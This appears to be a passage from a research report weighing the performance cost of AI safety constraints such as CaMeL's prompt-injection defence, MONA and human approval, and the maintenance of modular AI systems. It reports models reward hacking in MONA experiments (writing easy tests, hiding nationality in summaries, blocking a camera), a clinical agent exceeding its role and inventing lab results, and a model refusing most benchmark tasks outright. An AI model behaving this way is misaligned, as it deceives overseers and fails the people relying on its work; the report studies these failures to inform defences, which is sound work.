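How developers train the general model may also affect how it behaves in a small role. Drexler thought training would remove self-protection and resource gathering because they waste effort on a short task. But on a task that runs for days, preserving access, saving resources and working around obstacles can all raise the chance of finishing, so training could reward them. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo argued that if researchers produced capable systems by letting agents learn in open-ended simulated worlds, those agents would not be bounded in the way Drexler expected, even when people used them as services. Neither Ngo nor Drexler had measurements of how much behavior learned in training carries over to small roles.

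GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long histories, as the company trains its models to do. The model could do neither in a service that starts each step without memory. Memory helps in these games whatever the training, so the gain doesn't show how much the training contributed. To measure that, a developer would have to train two versions of one model, one with long tasks and one without, and compare them on short jobs that need no memory.

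If training on long tasks turned out to do harm, the developer could use a version saved before that stage for the narrow roles and keep the later version for work that needs it. The earlier version would lack any other improvements from the later training. Moonshot used a similar mix, though for a different reason, when it trained Kimi K2.5's orchestrator to direct frozen earlier versions of the model.

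## Whether safety constraints are the kind of knowledge the bitter lesson targets

A company that deploys one general model as many restricted copies deliberately gives up some performance. For example, a copy that translates documents but isn't allowed to open the customer's other files will sometimes choose a worse word than it would with access to them. If the bitter lesson applies to such limits, they will hold systems back more and more as computation grows.

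### Advice about winning and the rules of the game

Deep Blue's designers programmed it with the rules of chess and with knowledge about how to win, such as treating certain pawns as partly transparent to a rook. AlphaZero later used the rules without that knowledge. A program that could move its rooks diagonally would beat programs that couldn't, but people don't regard the rules as a handicap that more computation will overcome, because a win that breaks them doesn't count.

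Engineered domain knowledge is like advice. It tells a system how to succeed, and when it is wrong or incomplete, it steers the system away from better methods. Safety constraints are more like rules that limit which ways of succeeding are acceptable, and they can lower performance even when they are entirely correct.

*Scaling*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, makes a related distinction between two kinds of human contribution to engineering. Some, such as better optimisers or the transformer (the network design behind current language models), help a system make better use of computation. Others encode knowledge of a particular domain, and CeSIA reads the bitter lesson as a warning only against this second kind. A ban on spending money belongs to neither group, since it doesn't improve learning and contains no advice about the task.

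Designers can tell whether a feature is engineered knowledge or a constraint by asking what they should do if deleting it would raise the system's score. They should delete engineered knowledge, as Rajasekaran did with the sprints in his harness. Before deleting a constraint, they should ask what the system would newly be able to do without it.

| Design feature | Kind | What changes when the model improves |
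|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for writing a to-do list | Knowledge | The model plans well without them |
| A note that must list the last twelve transactions | Knowledge | The model may choose better what to record |
| No access to passwords | Constraint | The model still lacks the passwords |
| Human approval before each payment | Constraint | People have more payments to approve |
| A planner that may not carry out its own plan | Constraint | The planner may write clearer plans |
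| A fixed series of steps for a literature review | Mixed | The model may know a better series |
| Messages between components in plain text | Mixed | Text may carry less than the model could use |

The literature review is a mixed case because a human-chosen task breakdown combines a belief about how to review literature, expressed in the order of the steps, with a constraint that every step leave a result people can check. The bitter lesson applies to the belief. Developers can drop the belief and keep the constraint by letting the model choose its own steps and making it leave a readable record of each. Ought similarly prefers systems that decompose tasks as they run.

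Constraints also rest on beliefs, but about harm. A limit of £500 per payment, for example, assumes that no series of smaller payments would do the same damage, and a more capable system is more likely to find such a series. A mistaken constraint can therefore stop protecting anyone as computation grows, even though the system's performance may not suffer.

### How large the gap is at a given level of computation

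The following analysis of the performance gap, including the example of human approval, is original to this report.

Let $U(C)$ be the best performance that any system can reach with computation $C$, and let $P(C)$ be the best that any system can reach while obeying a constraint. The performance gap is

$$\Delta(C) = U(C) - P(C).$$

A safety constraint cannot raise the best performance a developer could achieve, because a developer without the constraint could build the same system. An actual restricted system may still outperform an actual unrestricted one, since neither is probably the best possible.

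In Sutton's cases, the performance of a system with built-in knowledge, $K(C)$, flattens because the knowledge gets in the way of better methods. There is no general reason for the performance of a restricted system, $P(C)$, to flatten, because the system can use any amount of search and learning within its limits. Its gap with an unrestricted system may therefore shrink, stay constant or grow.

Suppose a constraint only makes work more expensive, so that a restricted system needs $\kappa$ times as much computation for the same result:

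$$P(C) = U(C/\kappa).$$

If $\kappa = 1.88$ and the failure rate halves whenever computation quadruples, the restricted system fails $\sqrt{1.88} \approx 1.37$ times as often as the unrestricted one. The gap is 7.4 percentage points when the unrestricted system fails on 20% of tasks, and 0.7 points when it fails on 2%.

If performance has no ceiling, the same overhead can produce a constant gap. If each doubling of computation adds 50 points to a game-playing program's rating, the restricted program stays $50\log_2 1.88$, or about 46 points, behind the unrestricted one. The gap also stops shrinking when a constraint rules out part of the work. If 5% of requests require a payment, an assistant that is forbidden to make payments will fail on that 5% however much computation it has.

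The gap grows when the restricted system depends on something that computation doesn't improve, such as how fast people read. $P(C)$ then flattens while $U(C)$ keeps rising, and the two curves look just like Sutton's. A developer who saw only the curves could not tell whether bad advice or a sensible rule was holding the restricted system back.

### A two-minute approval

Suppose a person must approve each piece of work before an AI system delivers it, and the check takes two minutes. If the work takes $t$ minutes, approval increases the total time by a fraction $2/t$.

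| Time for the work | Time with approval | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 62 minutes | 3% |
| 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 20% |
| 1 minute | 3 minutes | 200% |
| 1 second | 2 minutes 1 second | 12,000% |

The rule and the reviewer's effort are the same in every row, and only the system gets faster. One reviewer can approve at most 30 pieces of work an hour, whatever computer produces them. The system could start other tasks while it waits for approval, but this wouldn't reduce the amount of reviewing. At 1,000 tasks an hour, the company would need more than 33 reviewers working without a break.

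The company may want to approve tasks in batches. One two-minute approval for every 60 one-minute tasks would bring the increase back to 3%, but would give the reviewer only two seconds per task. The company could instead send only the riskiest 2% of tasks for approval, which would add 4%. Safety would then depend mostly on how those tasks are selected, because nobody would review a dangerous task that the selection missed.

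Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that requests for confirmation also tire users, who tend to ignore them in practice. A rule may therefore impose little burden because nobody follows it any more.

Unlike a human reviewer, a permission check in ordinary code speeds up along with the system it limits, because both run on the same kind of hardware. The growing slowdown in the table comes from the human reviewer, not from requiring permission.

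### Planning without seeing the data

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a better test of these ideas because researchers have measured its drawbacks. Google DeepMind introduced it in 2025 to protect agents from instructions that outsiders hide in emails, web pages and other content. It builds on a design by the software developer Simon Willison, which uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted text. According to TechSpot, Willison praised CaMeL as the first credible protection against such attacks that doesn't depend on adding more AI.

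Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. In the design that *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes, a privileged model receives the user's request but never the notes. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, to find the notes, have them summarised and send the result. A quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks those labels and allows or blocks the action.

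The central rule of this design is that a model that reads untrusted text may not choose the actions. The rule doesn't specify how to find notes or write summaries, but it forces the privileged model to plan before it has seen the data, which lowers performance.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss with five models, using 112 tasks concerning industrial equipment and 97 everyday tasks such as handling email, payments and travel. In both sets, one agent delegated work to several specialised agents. The table shows the share of tasks completed with no attack present, first by ordinary agents and then by agents that each used CaMeL.

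| Model | Industrial, ordinary | Industrial, CaMeL | Everyday, ordinary | Everyday, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

On the industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered scores by 21.6 points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that more capable models lose less performance under the restriction, though the trend is not steady. That conclusion is fair, but much of the trend comes from GPT-5.5. Fable 5 lost 21.4 points on the industrial tasks, more than the much older GPT-4.1. Its results on the everyday tasks are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 outright. Peters-Gill and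 colleagues suggest that it may have associated features of the benchmark with attacks and responded cautiously. On the other 45, its score fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

Comparing point losses can also mislead when the models start from such different levels. On the everyday tasks, Flash-Lite and GPT-5.5 lost about the same number of points, but that was half of Flash-Lite's original score and about 15% of GPT-5.5's.

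Most failures occurred because a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths that its planner anticipated, whereas an ordinary agent can take another step when it discovers it needs one. In some industrial tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones. The program that had called it had no instruction to check the dates, so it continued. A better model could narrow the gap by anticipating more of these problems and writing programs that handle them. Better planning can't help when the actions themselves are in the untrusted text, as when a user asks an agent to do whatever an email says.

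Other reports disagree about the size of the loss. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of unprotected agents, which is too generous for most of the models above. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL and found that it completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw's own design, which lets the agent choose each step as it works, completed 59. The rerun used an adapted version of CaMeL's code, so the adaptation could account for part of the difference.

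Peters-Gill and colleagues didn't measure the effect of refusals either, because they ran CaMeL with no security policies switched on. They also had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, since the planner can't see an output before deciding how to use it.

### Lowering the cost of the same prohibition

Later work keeps the separation and tries to make it more efficient or stricter. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a plan before any of it runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of possible states and tests it against rules about the whole sequence of events. For example, a rule could require the security team's approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If some path through the plan breaks the rule, the checker returns that path, and the planner uses it to repair the plan. The agent then avoids starting long tasks that would end in a refusal.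 The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

Peters-Gill and colleagues made the prohibition stricter. Their version separates instructions from data whenever one agent gives work to another, so the second agent's planner never reads the data. This lowered performance on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, which they call modest. Their figures imply a further drop of 8.7 points on the everyday tasks, which seems more substantial.

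Odersky and colleagues instead have agents write code in a programming language whose compiler tracks what each piece of code is allowed to access. An agent can process a classified document, for example, but the compiler rejects any code that could send its contents elsewhere. The researchers report no significant loss in task performance. Their agent can still read ordinary web pages and change its plans in response, which CaMeL's planner can't do, so the smaller performance loss partly reflects a weaker restriction.

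The hardest test so far comes from agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, normally after every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner instead writes one long program in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. A separate vision model reports what is on the screen, and the program selects the branch. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for the simpler office tasks on which researchers had tested CaMeL before.

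The headline result is that the design retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the restriction, the restricted system completed 62, counting a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, it completed 31, or 28%. The 57% doesn't measure the gap at equal computation, because it leaves out any additional tasks the unrestricted agent could have done with five attempts. Foerster and colleagues also limited the unrestricted agent to 15 steps, which probably helped lower its overall score from a published 58.1% to 37.7%.

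They also report a 19% improvement for a small open model. A frontier model did the planning in that comparison, so the improvement isn't evidence that the restriction itself helps. The improvement also required three attempts.

The planner needed more than the prohibition to manage this. Engineers expanded its instructions with routines for handling cookie banners, checking whether a browser was already open and recovering from failed clicks, and told it to observe, verify and then act. On 60 tasks with three attempts each, this guidance and a new verification tool raised the number completed from 11 to 35.

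The constraint therefore added engineered knowledge to the design. The bitter lesson applies to this knowledge, but here it favours the safety design, because a better planner might supply the missing fallback branches itself. The choice of planner already mattered more than the choice of vision model. With five attempts, three very different vision models completed between 65.0% and 68.3% of the same 60 tasks. When Foerster and colleagues compared nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed the most, 12, while weaker planners left out fallback branches.

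Designs that enforce the same prohibition can also differ widely in how many tokens they use. The design that writes its plan once used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unrestricted agent. Another design, Fides, hides the untrusted data from its planner but consults the planner again at every step. It completed about the same share of tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens. A company that tried only Fides might therefore reject the whole idea because of one implementation's token use.

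### Limiting how far ahead training rewards a plan

CaMeL limits what a model sees while it plans, whereas MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), also from Google DeepMind, limits what a model learns to plan for. MONA is meant to prevent an agent from learning a series of steps that earns a high score in a way nobody intended (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The paper's senior author, Rohin Shah, had argued earlier that integrated systems would outperform structured ones.

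Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action $a_i$ for its effect on the whole sum of rewards,

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. If an early action makes a later reward easier to obtain, training reinforces it, whether or not people would approve. MONA drops the later terms and trains on

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A},$$

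where $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to make long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance. It also still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step, much like Drexler's adviser, whose reward could depend on winning the client's agreement.

In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, even if they were too simple to expose a bad program. The model learned under ordinary training to write easy tests and then poor programs that passed them. Its measured score was lower with MONA, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. MONA therefore created a gap if $U$ and $P$ stand for measured reward, but the restricted model was ahead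 on the quality that people wanted.

A second experiment had a model remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide whether to lend using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, the right answer always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary and scored higher than it could have without that information. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality. More computation would not close this gap, because the extra accuracy came from using nationality, which the rule forbids.

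In a third test, a simple grid world, an agent could block a camera and collect a reward twice. The further ahead the agent was trained to plan, the more likely it was to do so. But when the overseer's estimates were poor, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to do the task well. Developers would therefore have to find a horizon long enough for the task and short enough to prevent the cheating.

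These experiments are small. The two with language models used Gemini 1.5 Flash and tasks of only two steps, and Farquhar and colleagues built all three so that cheating would be rewarded. The experiments still isolate the cause well, because both kinds of training used the same rewards. The method also depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. When the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of the model did next, the model began to use nationality again.

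The bitter lesson threatens MONA more than CaMeL. The overseer's approval reflects human beliefs about which steps are good, so it is partly engineered knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent will earn less reward than an ordinarily trained one "almost by definition". Their example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled experts at first but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned it. The gap in reward could grow as systems discover more good plans that overseers don't recognise.

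Judging a plan is often easier than producing one, so MONA agents could still exceed human performance. Overseers could also improve their judgments by asking a research team or a prediction market for an estimate, and presumably by using AI critics that improve with computation.

### Safety methods that improve with computation

In *The Sweet Lesson* (2025), AI safety researcher Jesse Hoogland argues, as a corollary of Sutton's essay, that solutions to AI safety should scale with computation. In a debate between AI assistants, for example, a longer and deeper exchange should give people more confidence in the result. In AI control, one team designs safeguards while another tries to defeat them, and running the contest for longer should give a better estimate of the risk. Hoogland also cites Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a guardrail whose estimates of danger become more reliable the longer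 it computes.

Improvement is not enough, however, so Hoogland wants theorists to work out where each method would end up with unlimited resources and whether that end point is safe. A commenter on his essay gave the example of reward hacking against a learned judge, which happens less when the judge is larger. More computation therefore has to go to the judge as well as to the system it checks.

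Stephen McAleer's talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control* presented a similar view, that alignment needs techniques that scale with the computation used in reinforcement learning. Noam Brown gave the talk because McAleer could not attend, and said he disagreed with some of the material.

The two-minute approval fails Hoogland's requirement because a person learns no more in two minutes when computers get faster. AI critics could meet it because they could examine more of a plan in the same two minutes each year. CaMeL fits the requirement less neatly, since keeping the planner away from untrusted text protects it equally well at every level of computation, and only the overhead needs to fall. Hoogland's rule makes sense for methods that judge an AI system's behaviour, but it is too strict for methods that block access, as CaMeL does.

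*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, applies Sutton's idea to the choice of research problems. The researchers compared scores on safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of open models and found a strong correlation for about half of the benchmarks. Truthfulness and agreement with human preferences tended to improve with capability, while bias and resistance to adaptive attacks were fairly weakly related to it. More capable models did worse at avoiding flattery and at limiting knowledge useful for weapons. The researchers conclude that safety research should address problems that scale won't solve, since capability research will shrink the others.

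Hoogland says his own point is about what solutions should look like, so the two arguments are compatible. A researcher could choose a problem that gets worse with scale and look for a solution that improves with scale.

The correlations are a weaker guide to the future than the paper's title suggests. A reader objected that newer models are often both more capable and more heavily trained for safety, which could produce a correlation by itself. A co-author agreed that the correlations don't establish a cause and called them a starting point. They had also seen one of the correlations change, with truthfulness less closely tied to capability in weaker models. Even if a benchmark shows that more capable models are more truthful, it can't replace a constraint, because a truthful agent with a company's passwords can still make an expensive mistake.

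### What competition does to a constraint

A safety constraint usually binds only the developer who adopts it, unlike the rules of chess, which bind both players. A customer comparing two agents sees that one finishes more work. If the other is slower, the effect on the customer's bill is the same whether the cause is obsolete engineered knowledge or a sensible safety constraint. Distinguishing constraints from engineered knowledge therefore explains why an agent is slower but doesn't reduce its competitive disadvantage.

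CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's performance by 5 to 13 percentage points, a loss that customers could notice. The extra computation also causes delay. If the price of computation halves every two years, a design that needs 1.88 times as much computation reaches a given level of performance at the same price about 22 months later than one without the overhead. With Fides's overhead of 29.6 times, the delay would be almost ten years.

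The designers of these methods acknowledge the loss of capability. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because the risks it addresses are still limited. They expect it to become useful with strongly superhuman systems, but those are also the systems most likely to find valuable plans that overseers can't recognise. Developers might therefore have to give up the most performance when they most need MONA's protection.

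A developer that also pays for the harm may still choose the constraint. CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate on the industrial tasks from 87.5% to 82.1%. If each completed task is worth £1, the constraint costs 5.4 pence per attempted task. If each incident costs £50,000, the constraint pays for itself when it prevents more than one incident per roughly 926,000 tasks.

If the company bears only a third of the damage and its customers bear the rest, it will adopt the constraint only if there would be more than one incident in about 309,000 tasks without it. Between these two rates, the constraint is worth having but the company loses money by adopting it. Access limits that protect a firm's own data are therefore easier to sustain than limits on harm to strangers. Liability for crashes could give carmakers a reason to keep a separate validation layer around a learned driver.

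The distinction between knowledge and constraint does matter when deciding what to do about the slowdown. A developer can delete obsolete advice without making anyone worse off, but deleting a constraint may harm someone else. That is a reason for a law or an industry standard that applies to every competitor. Such a rule wouldn't make the work any faster, but it would prevent competitors that obeyed it from gaining an advantage by dropping the constraint, although developers it didn't cover could still do so.

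## Repairing, updating and debugging systems made of parts

Even if no law required a decomposed design, a company might accept lower performance from one that was easier to maintain. With separate components, engineers hope to trace a fault to one component, replace it without retraining the others, test each component against its own specification, and remove data or abilities they no longer want.

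Conventional software often provides the first three because a programmer specifies what each module accepts and returns. Anyone can replace a sorting routine with a faster one, since both return the same sorted list. A component trained on examples has no such complete specification, and other components may come to depend on behavior that nobody wrote down. Joint training strengthens this dependence, but it can also arise when components are trained separately.

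### Tracing a fault to one component

To trace a fault, engineers need a full record of the messages between components and a way to tell good messages from bad ones. A conventional program often stops with an error where it fails, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can continue silently after a bad early decision whose effects appear many steps later.

Language models are poor at finding that decision. In 2025, *AgenTracer* found that leading reasoning models were generally less than 10% accurate. In *ReCast* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna examined failed runs step by step and picked the step that caused the failure in 16% to 32% of them, depending on the set of runs. The open model Qwen3.5-27B did about as well.

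Models trained specifically for failure attribution can score much higher, but some of those scores are misleading. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), small models trained on one benchmark's labels reached 99.7% to 100% accuracy, 41 points above GPT-4.1. They had learned to look for where the agent's reasoning stopped. Adding relevant reasoning after that place lowered their accuracy by 31 to 99 points.

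The correct answer is also often in doubt. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), two people gave exactly the same answer for only 15 of 30 failed runs. Judges based on GPT-6 found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs, whereas one person found none and the other found one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that failures often have several plausible causes, and that models seemed so bad at identifying causes largely because the benchmarks were flawed. The low scores may therefore understate how much these models can help. *Who&When Pro* avoids disputed labels by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting a fault, which has produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes.

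Engineers can get better evidence by running a step again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that has the agent retake a step and measures how the chance of success changes. Suppose that continuing from just before a step succeeds 40% of the time, and continuing from just after it succeeds 10% of the time. The step lowered the chance of success by 30 percentage points, even if it looks reasonable in the record. The drawback is the amount of computation, since testing every step of a 61-step run with 50 continuations each would take about 3,000 partial runs.

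Replay also needs an environment that behaves the same way each time. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* could reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs, because the rest had printed values that change from one run to the next. Its tests cast doubt on blaming a step after only reading through the run. The estimated chance of success did not drop at nine of the 12 tested steps blamed by a model, or at five of the ten blamed by a person.

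### A better component that makes the system worse

An engineer can safely replace a component only if the next component can use the new output, errors included, as well as it used the old. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine-learning systems rarely meet this condition, and summed up the problem as "changing anything changes everything". A learned model weighs each input in light of the others, so changing one input can change how the model should use all the rest.

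One of their cases concerns an input that is consistently wrong. The model that receives it learns to compensate, and then somebody corrects the input. Suppose a delivery company has one component that predicts how many minutes away a van is, and another that decides what to tell the customer. The first component's predictions are 10 minutes too low on average, with a random error of 3 minutes. The second has learned from past deliveries to add 10 minutes. Engineers then install a new first component with no bias and a random error of only 2 minutes. For a bias $b$ and a random error $\sigma$, the typical error is

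$$\sqrt{b^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

| System | Error of the first component | Error the customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Old first component, old second | 10.4 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| New first component, old second | 2.0 minutes | 10.2 minutes |
| New first component, refitted second | 2.0 minutes | 2.0 minutes |

The first component became five times as accurate, and the customer's error more than tripled until the engineers refitted the second.

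A safety check can fail in the same way. Suppose a component reports twice the true risk of each action, and a monitor blocks actions that score above 40% to stop those with a true risk above 20%. If engineers replace the component with an accurate one but don't change the monitor's threshold, actions with a true risk between 20% and 40% will pass.

Refitting requires engineers to know which components use the output. Sculley and colleagues warn of "undeclared consumers", systems that read a model's predictions without the model's owners knowing. They also describe chains in which each model corrects the one before it, and improving any single model makes the whole system worse.

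Refitting may not be enough either. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studied a system that finds cars and pedestrians using two cameras. One component estimates how far each point shifts between the two images, which gives its distance, and detectors then search the resulting three-dimensional map. A different training objective reduced the first component's average error from 1.28 to 1.21. But one car detector's precision score fell from 39.91 to 38.75, even after the detector was retrained on the new maps.

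The average did not show that the new component's error was lower within 20 metres (1.21 compared with 1.32) but higher beyond 40 metres (1.20 compared with 1.12). Most of the cars were far away. More accurate distances do help in general, since perfect ones would have raised the detector's score to 68.06.

One pedestrian detector's score fell further, from 34.42 to 27.64, although the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new component was better. The detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, and Wu and colleagues think that noisier data about them interfered with what it learned. When they trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new component raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20, close to the original 34.42. A second detector ended up better than before.

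Wu and colleagues suggest making interfaces stricter, for example by calibrating a component so that events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Calibration would have prevented the risk monitor's failure described above, but not the car detector's, which came from where its errors occurred.

### When the provider upgrades the model

Many components in current agent systems are calls to another company's general model. That company decides when to retire the model, and its customers then have to replace the components that call it.

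Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how performance on individual questions changes in such an upgrade. They asked each of three OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times per question, with the same prompts and settings. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

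| Upgrade | Test | Average change, points | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

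Every upgrade made results on some questions reliably worse, even when the average rose. The rates of decline would probably be lower on easier work, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still had inconsistent results.

The 3.9-point loss in following instructions shrank to 0.04 points under a scoring rule that ignores superficial differences in format. A person might not notice such differences, but they could break a program that expects an exact format. Making interfaces tolerate small variations is therefore an easy way to prevent some upgrade failures.

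Changes in judgement are harder to absorb. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Upgrading from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 lost 22.6% of the judgements the older model had got right. Upgrading from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 lost 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another, so the risk depends on the prompt as well as the model. The newer models can still be better overall. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of correct judgements, while moving back lost 21.8%.

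Providers also rarely disclose regressions, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which proposes that developers block an upgrade until it passes tests drawn from their own application. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends staying on a fixed model version where the provider allows it, and keeping a few test cases that reveal a change in behaviour. Developers can use a fixed version only until the provider retires it, unless they hold the weights themselves.

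A single agent has the same regressions, but a decomposed design can keep the old model in the roles where the new one does worse. Five roles and two model versions give 32 combinations. Changing one role at a time takes only five tests, but those tests will miss faults that appear only when two roles both use the new version.

### Testing a component by itself

A test of one component is useful if it uses inputs like those the component will receive and measures what the next component needs. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the component tests did not meet both conditions. The researchers divided the diagnosis of abdominal pain into gathering information, interpreting laboratory results and naming the disease. They tested eight models at each task on 1,190 real cases, then combined the best model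 for each task and tested the combination on another 1,190.

The combination of winners diagnosed 67.7% of patients correctly, compared with 77.4% for the best of the other three-part systems and 75.6% for the best single model. In the combination, GPT-4o gathered the information and sometimes stopped before ordering an essential scan. Gemini 2.0 Flash then tried to order tests itself, which its role did not allow, and invented the results. This happened in 13.9% of cases. The better three-part system nearly reversed the roles. Gemini gathered and interpreted the information, GPT-4o made the diagnosis, and the system invented results in 0.4% of cases.

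Bedi and colleagues blame poor compatibility between the models, but the score they used for the first task was also a bad proxy. A model scored well if it used few medical tests to cover the categories in clinical guidelines, and across all the systems this score had almost no correlation with correct diagnosis (−0.057). They might have selected a different model if the score had penalised missing scans.

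Components can also interfere with one another within a single agent. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested 32 combinations of five harness components with the small model Llama 3.1 8B on questions that require several facts. Tool use alone scored 0.284, and adding one to four other components lowered the score by 26% to 33% on average. Larger models may be less affected, but the result is a reason not to choose components one by one.

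Testing in isolation works much better for components with exact specifications, such as the certificate checker in ARIA's plan or code that refuses a payment above a fixed limit. These components do so little that engineers can specify them completely, and many safety constraints need only components like these.

### Adding and removing what a model has learned

Developers can't easily remove a subject from a general model after training, because the knowledge is spread through its weights. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a model with removable parts. It is a *mixture of experts*, a network in which each layer has several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that selects which of them process each token. Developers normally train all the experts and the router together.

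FlexOlmo starts from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public text. Each owner of private data copies that model's blocks to make a new expert, then trains the copy on the private data alongside the original blocks, which stay frozen. Because every expert learns to work with the same public model, it also learns to work with experts it was not trained with. The owners share the finished weights but not their data.

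Each owner also supplies a vector $r_i$ that represents the expert's subject. For a token with internal representation $x$, the router gives expert $i$ the score $r_i \cdot x$, and the layer combines the outputs $M_i(x)$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores:

$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} \text{softmax}(r_i \cdot x)\, M_i(x).$$

A developer adds an expert by adding its blocks and its vector, and removes it by deleting both. No further training is necessary, although briefly tuning the router on public text improves the scores. The frozen public model is the interface, and it gives all the experts a common internal representation.

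Shi and colleagues compared this method with ordinary joint training on public text, mathematics, code and educational material. These are averages over 24 tests:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Experts trained without the frozen public model beside them | 38.8 |
| Joint training, equal computation, half the data | 46.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, twice the computation, all the data | 51.5 |

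Experts trained without a common reference were almost useless when combined. With one, FlexOlmo scored slightly higher than joint training at equal computation, but 3.7 points lower than joint training with all the data and twice the computation. The gap was widest on programming, where FlexOlmo scored 17.3 and joint training scored 27.0. A later version scored 52.8, compared with 49.8 for a conventional model trained with the same computation, but needed 2.5 times as much computation to run.

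Removing the news expert made FlexOlmo worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks. The removal is complete because no other expert trained on the news data. A developer who had tuned the router would probably need to tune it again, since the tuning uses public texts chosen because they resemble the private ones.

However, removing data does not necessarily remove an ability. The expert trained on mathematics scored 18.1 on the programming tests, compared with 22.4 for the expert trained on code and 1.0 for the public model, so deleting the code expert might leave much of the model's programming ability in place. To be able to remove dangerous chemistry, a developer would have to keep it out of the public text and every other expert's data.

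### Whether a hand-written process is easier to predict

Vendrov's doubt about Ought's approach also applies to debugging. He thought that long human-written software might fail less predictably than a trained system. He accepted that adversarial inputs can make either kind of system fail badly, but thought engineers could probably generate such inputs automatically for a trained system, and so guard against them.

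Some of the evidence supports him. Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature system may be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% code for connecting general-purpose packages. They also cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. In the car-detection system, by contrast, the failure came from the new training objective, which gave more weight to errors at short range.

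The reply to Vendrov concerned unfamiliar situations, where knowing the objective helps less because training included no examples of them. But components also encounter unfamiliar situations, as Gemini did when it had to make a diagnosis without a scan.

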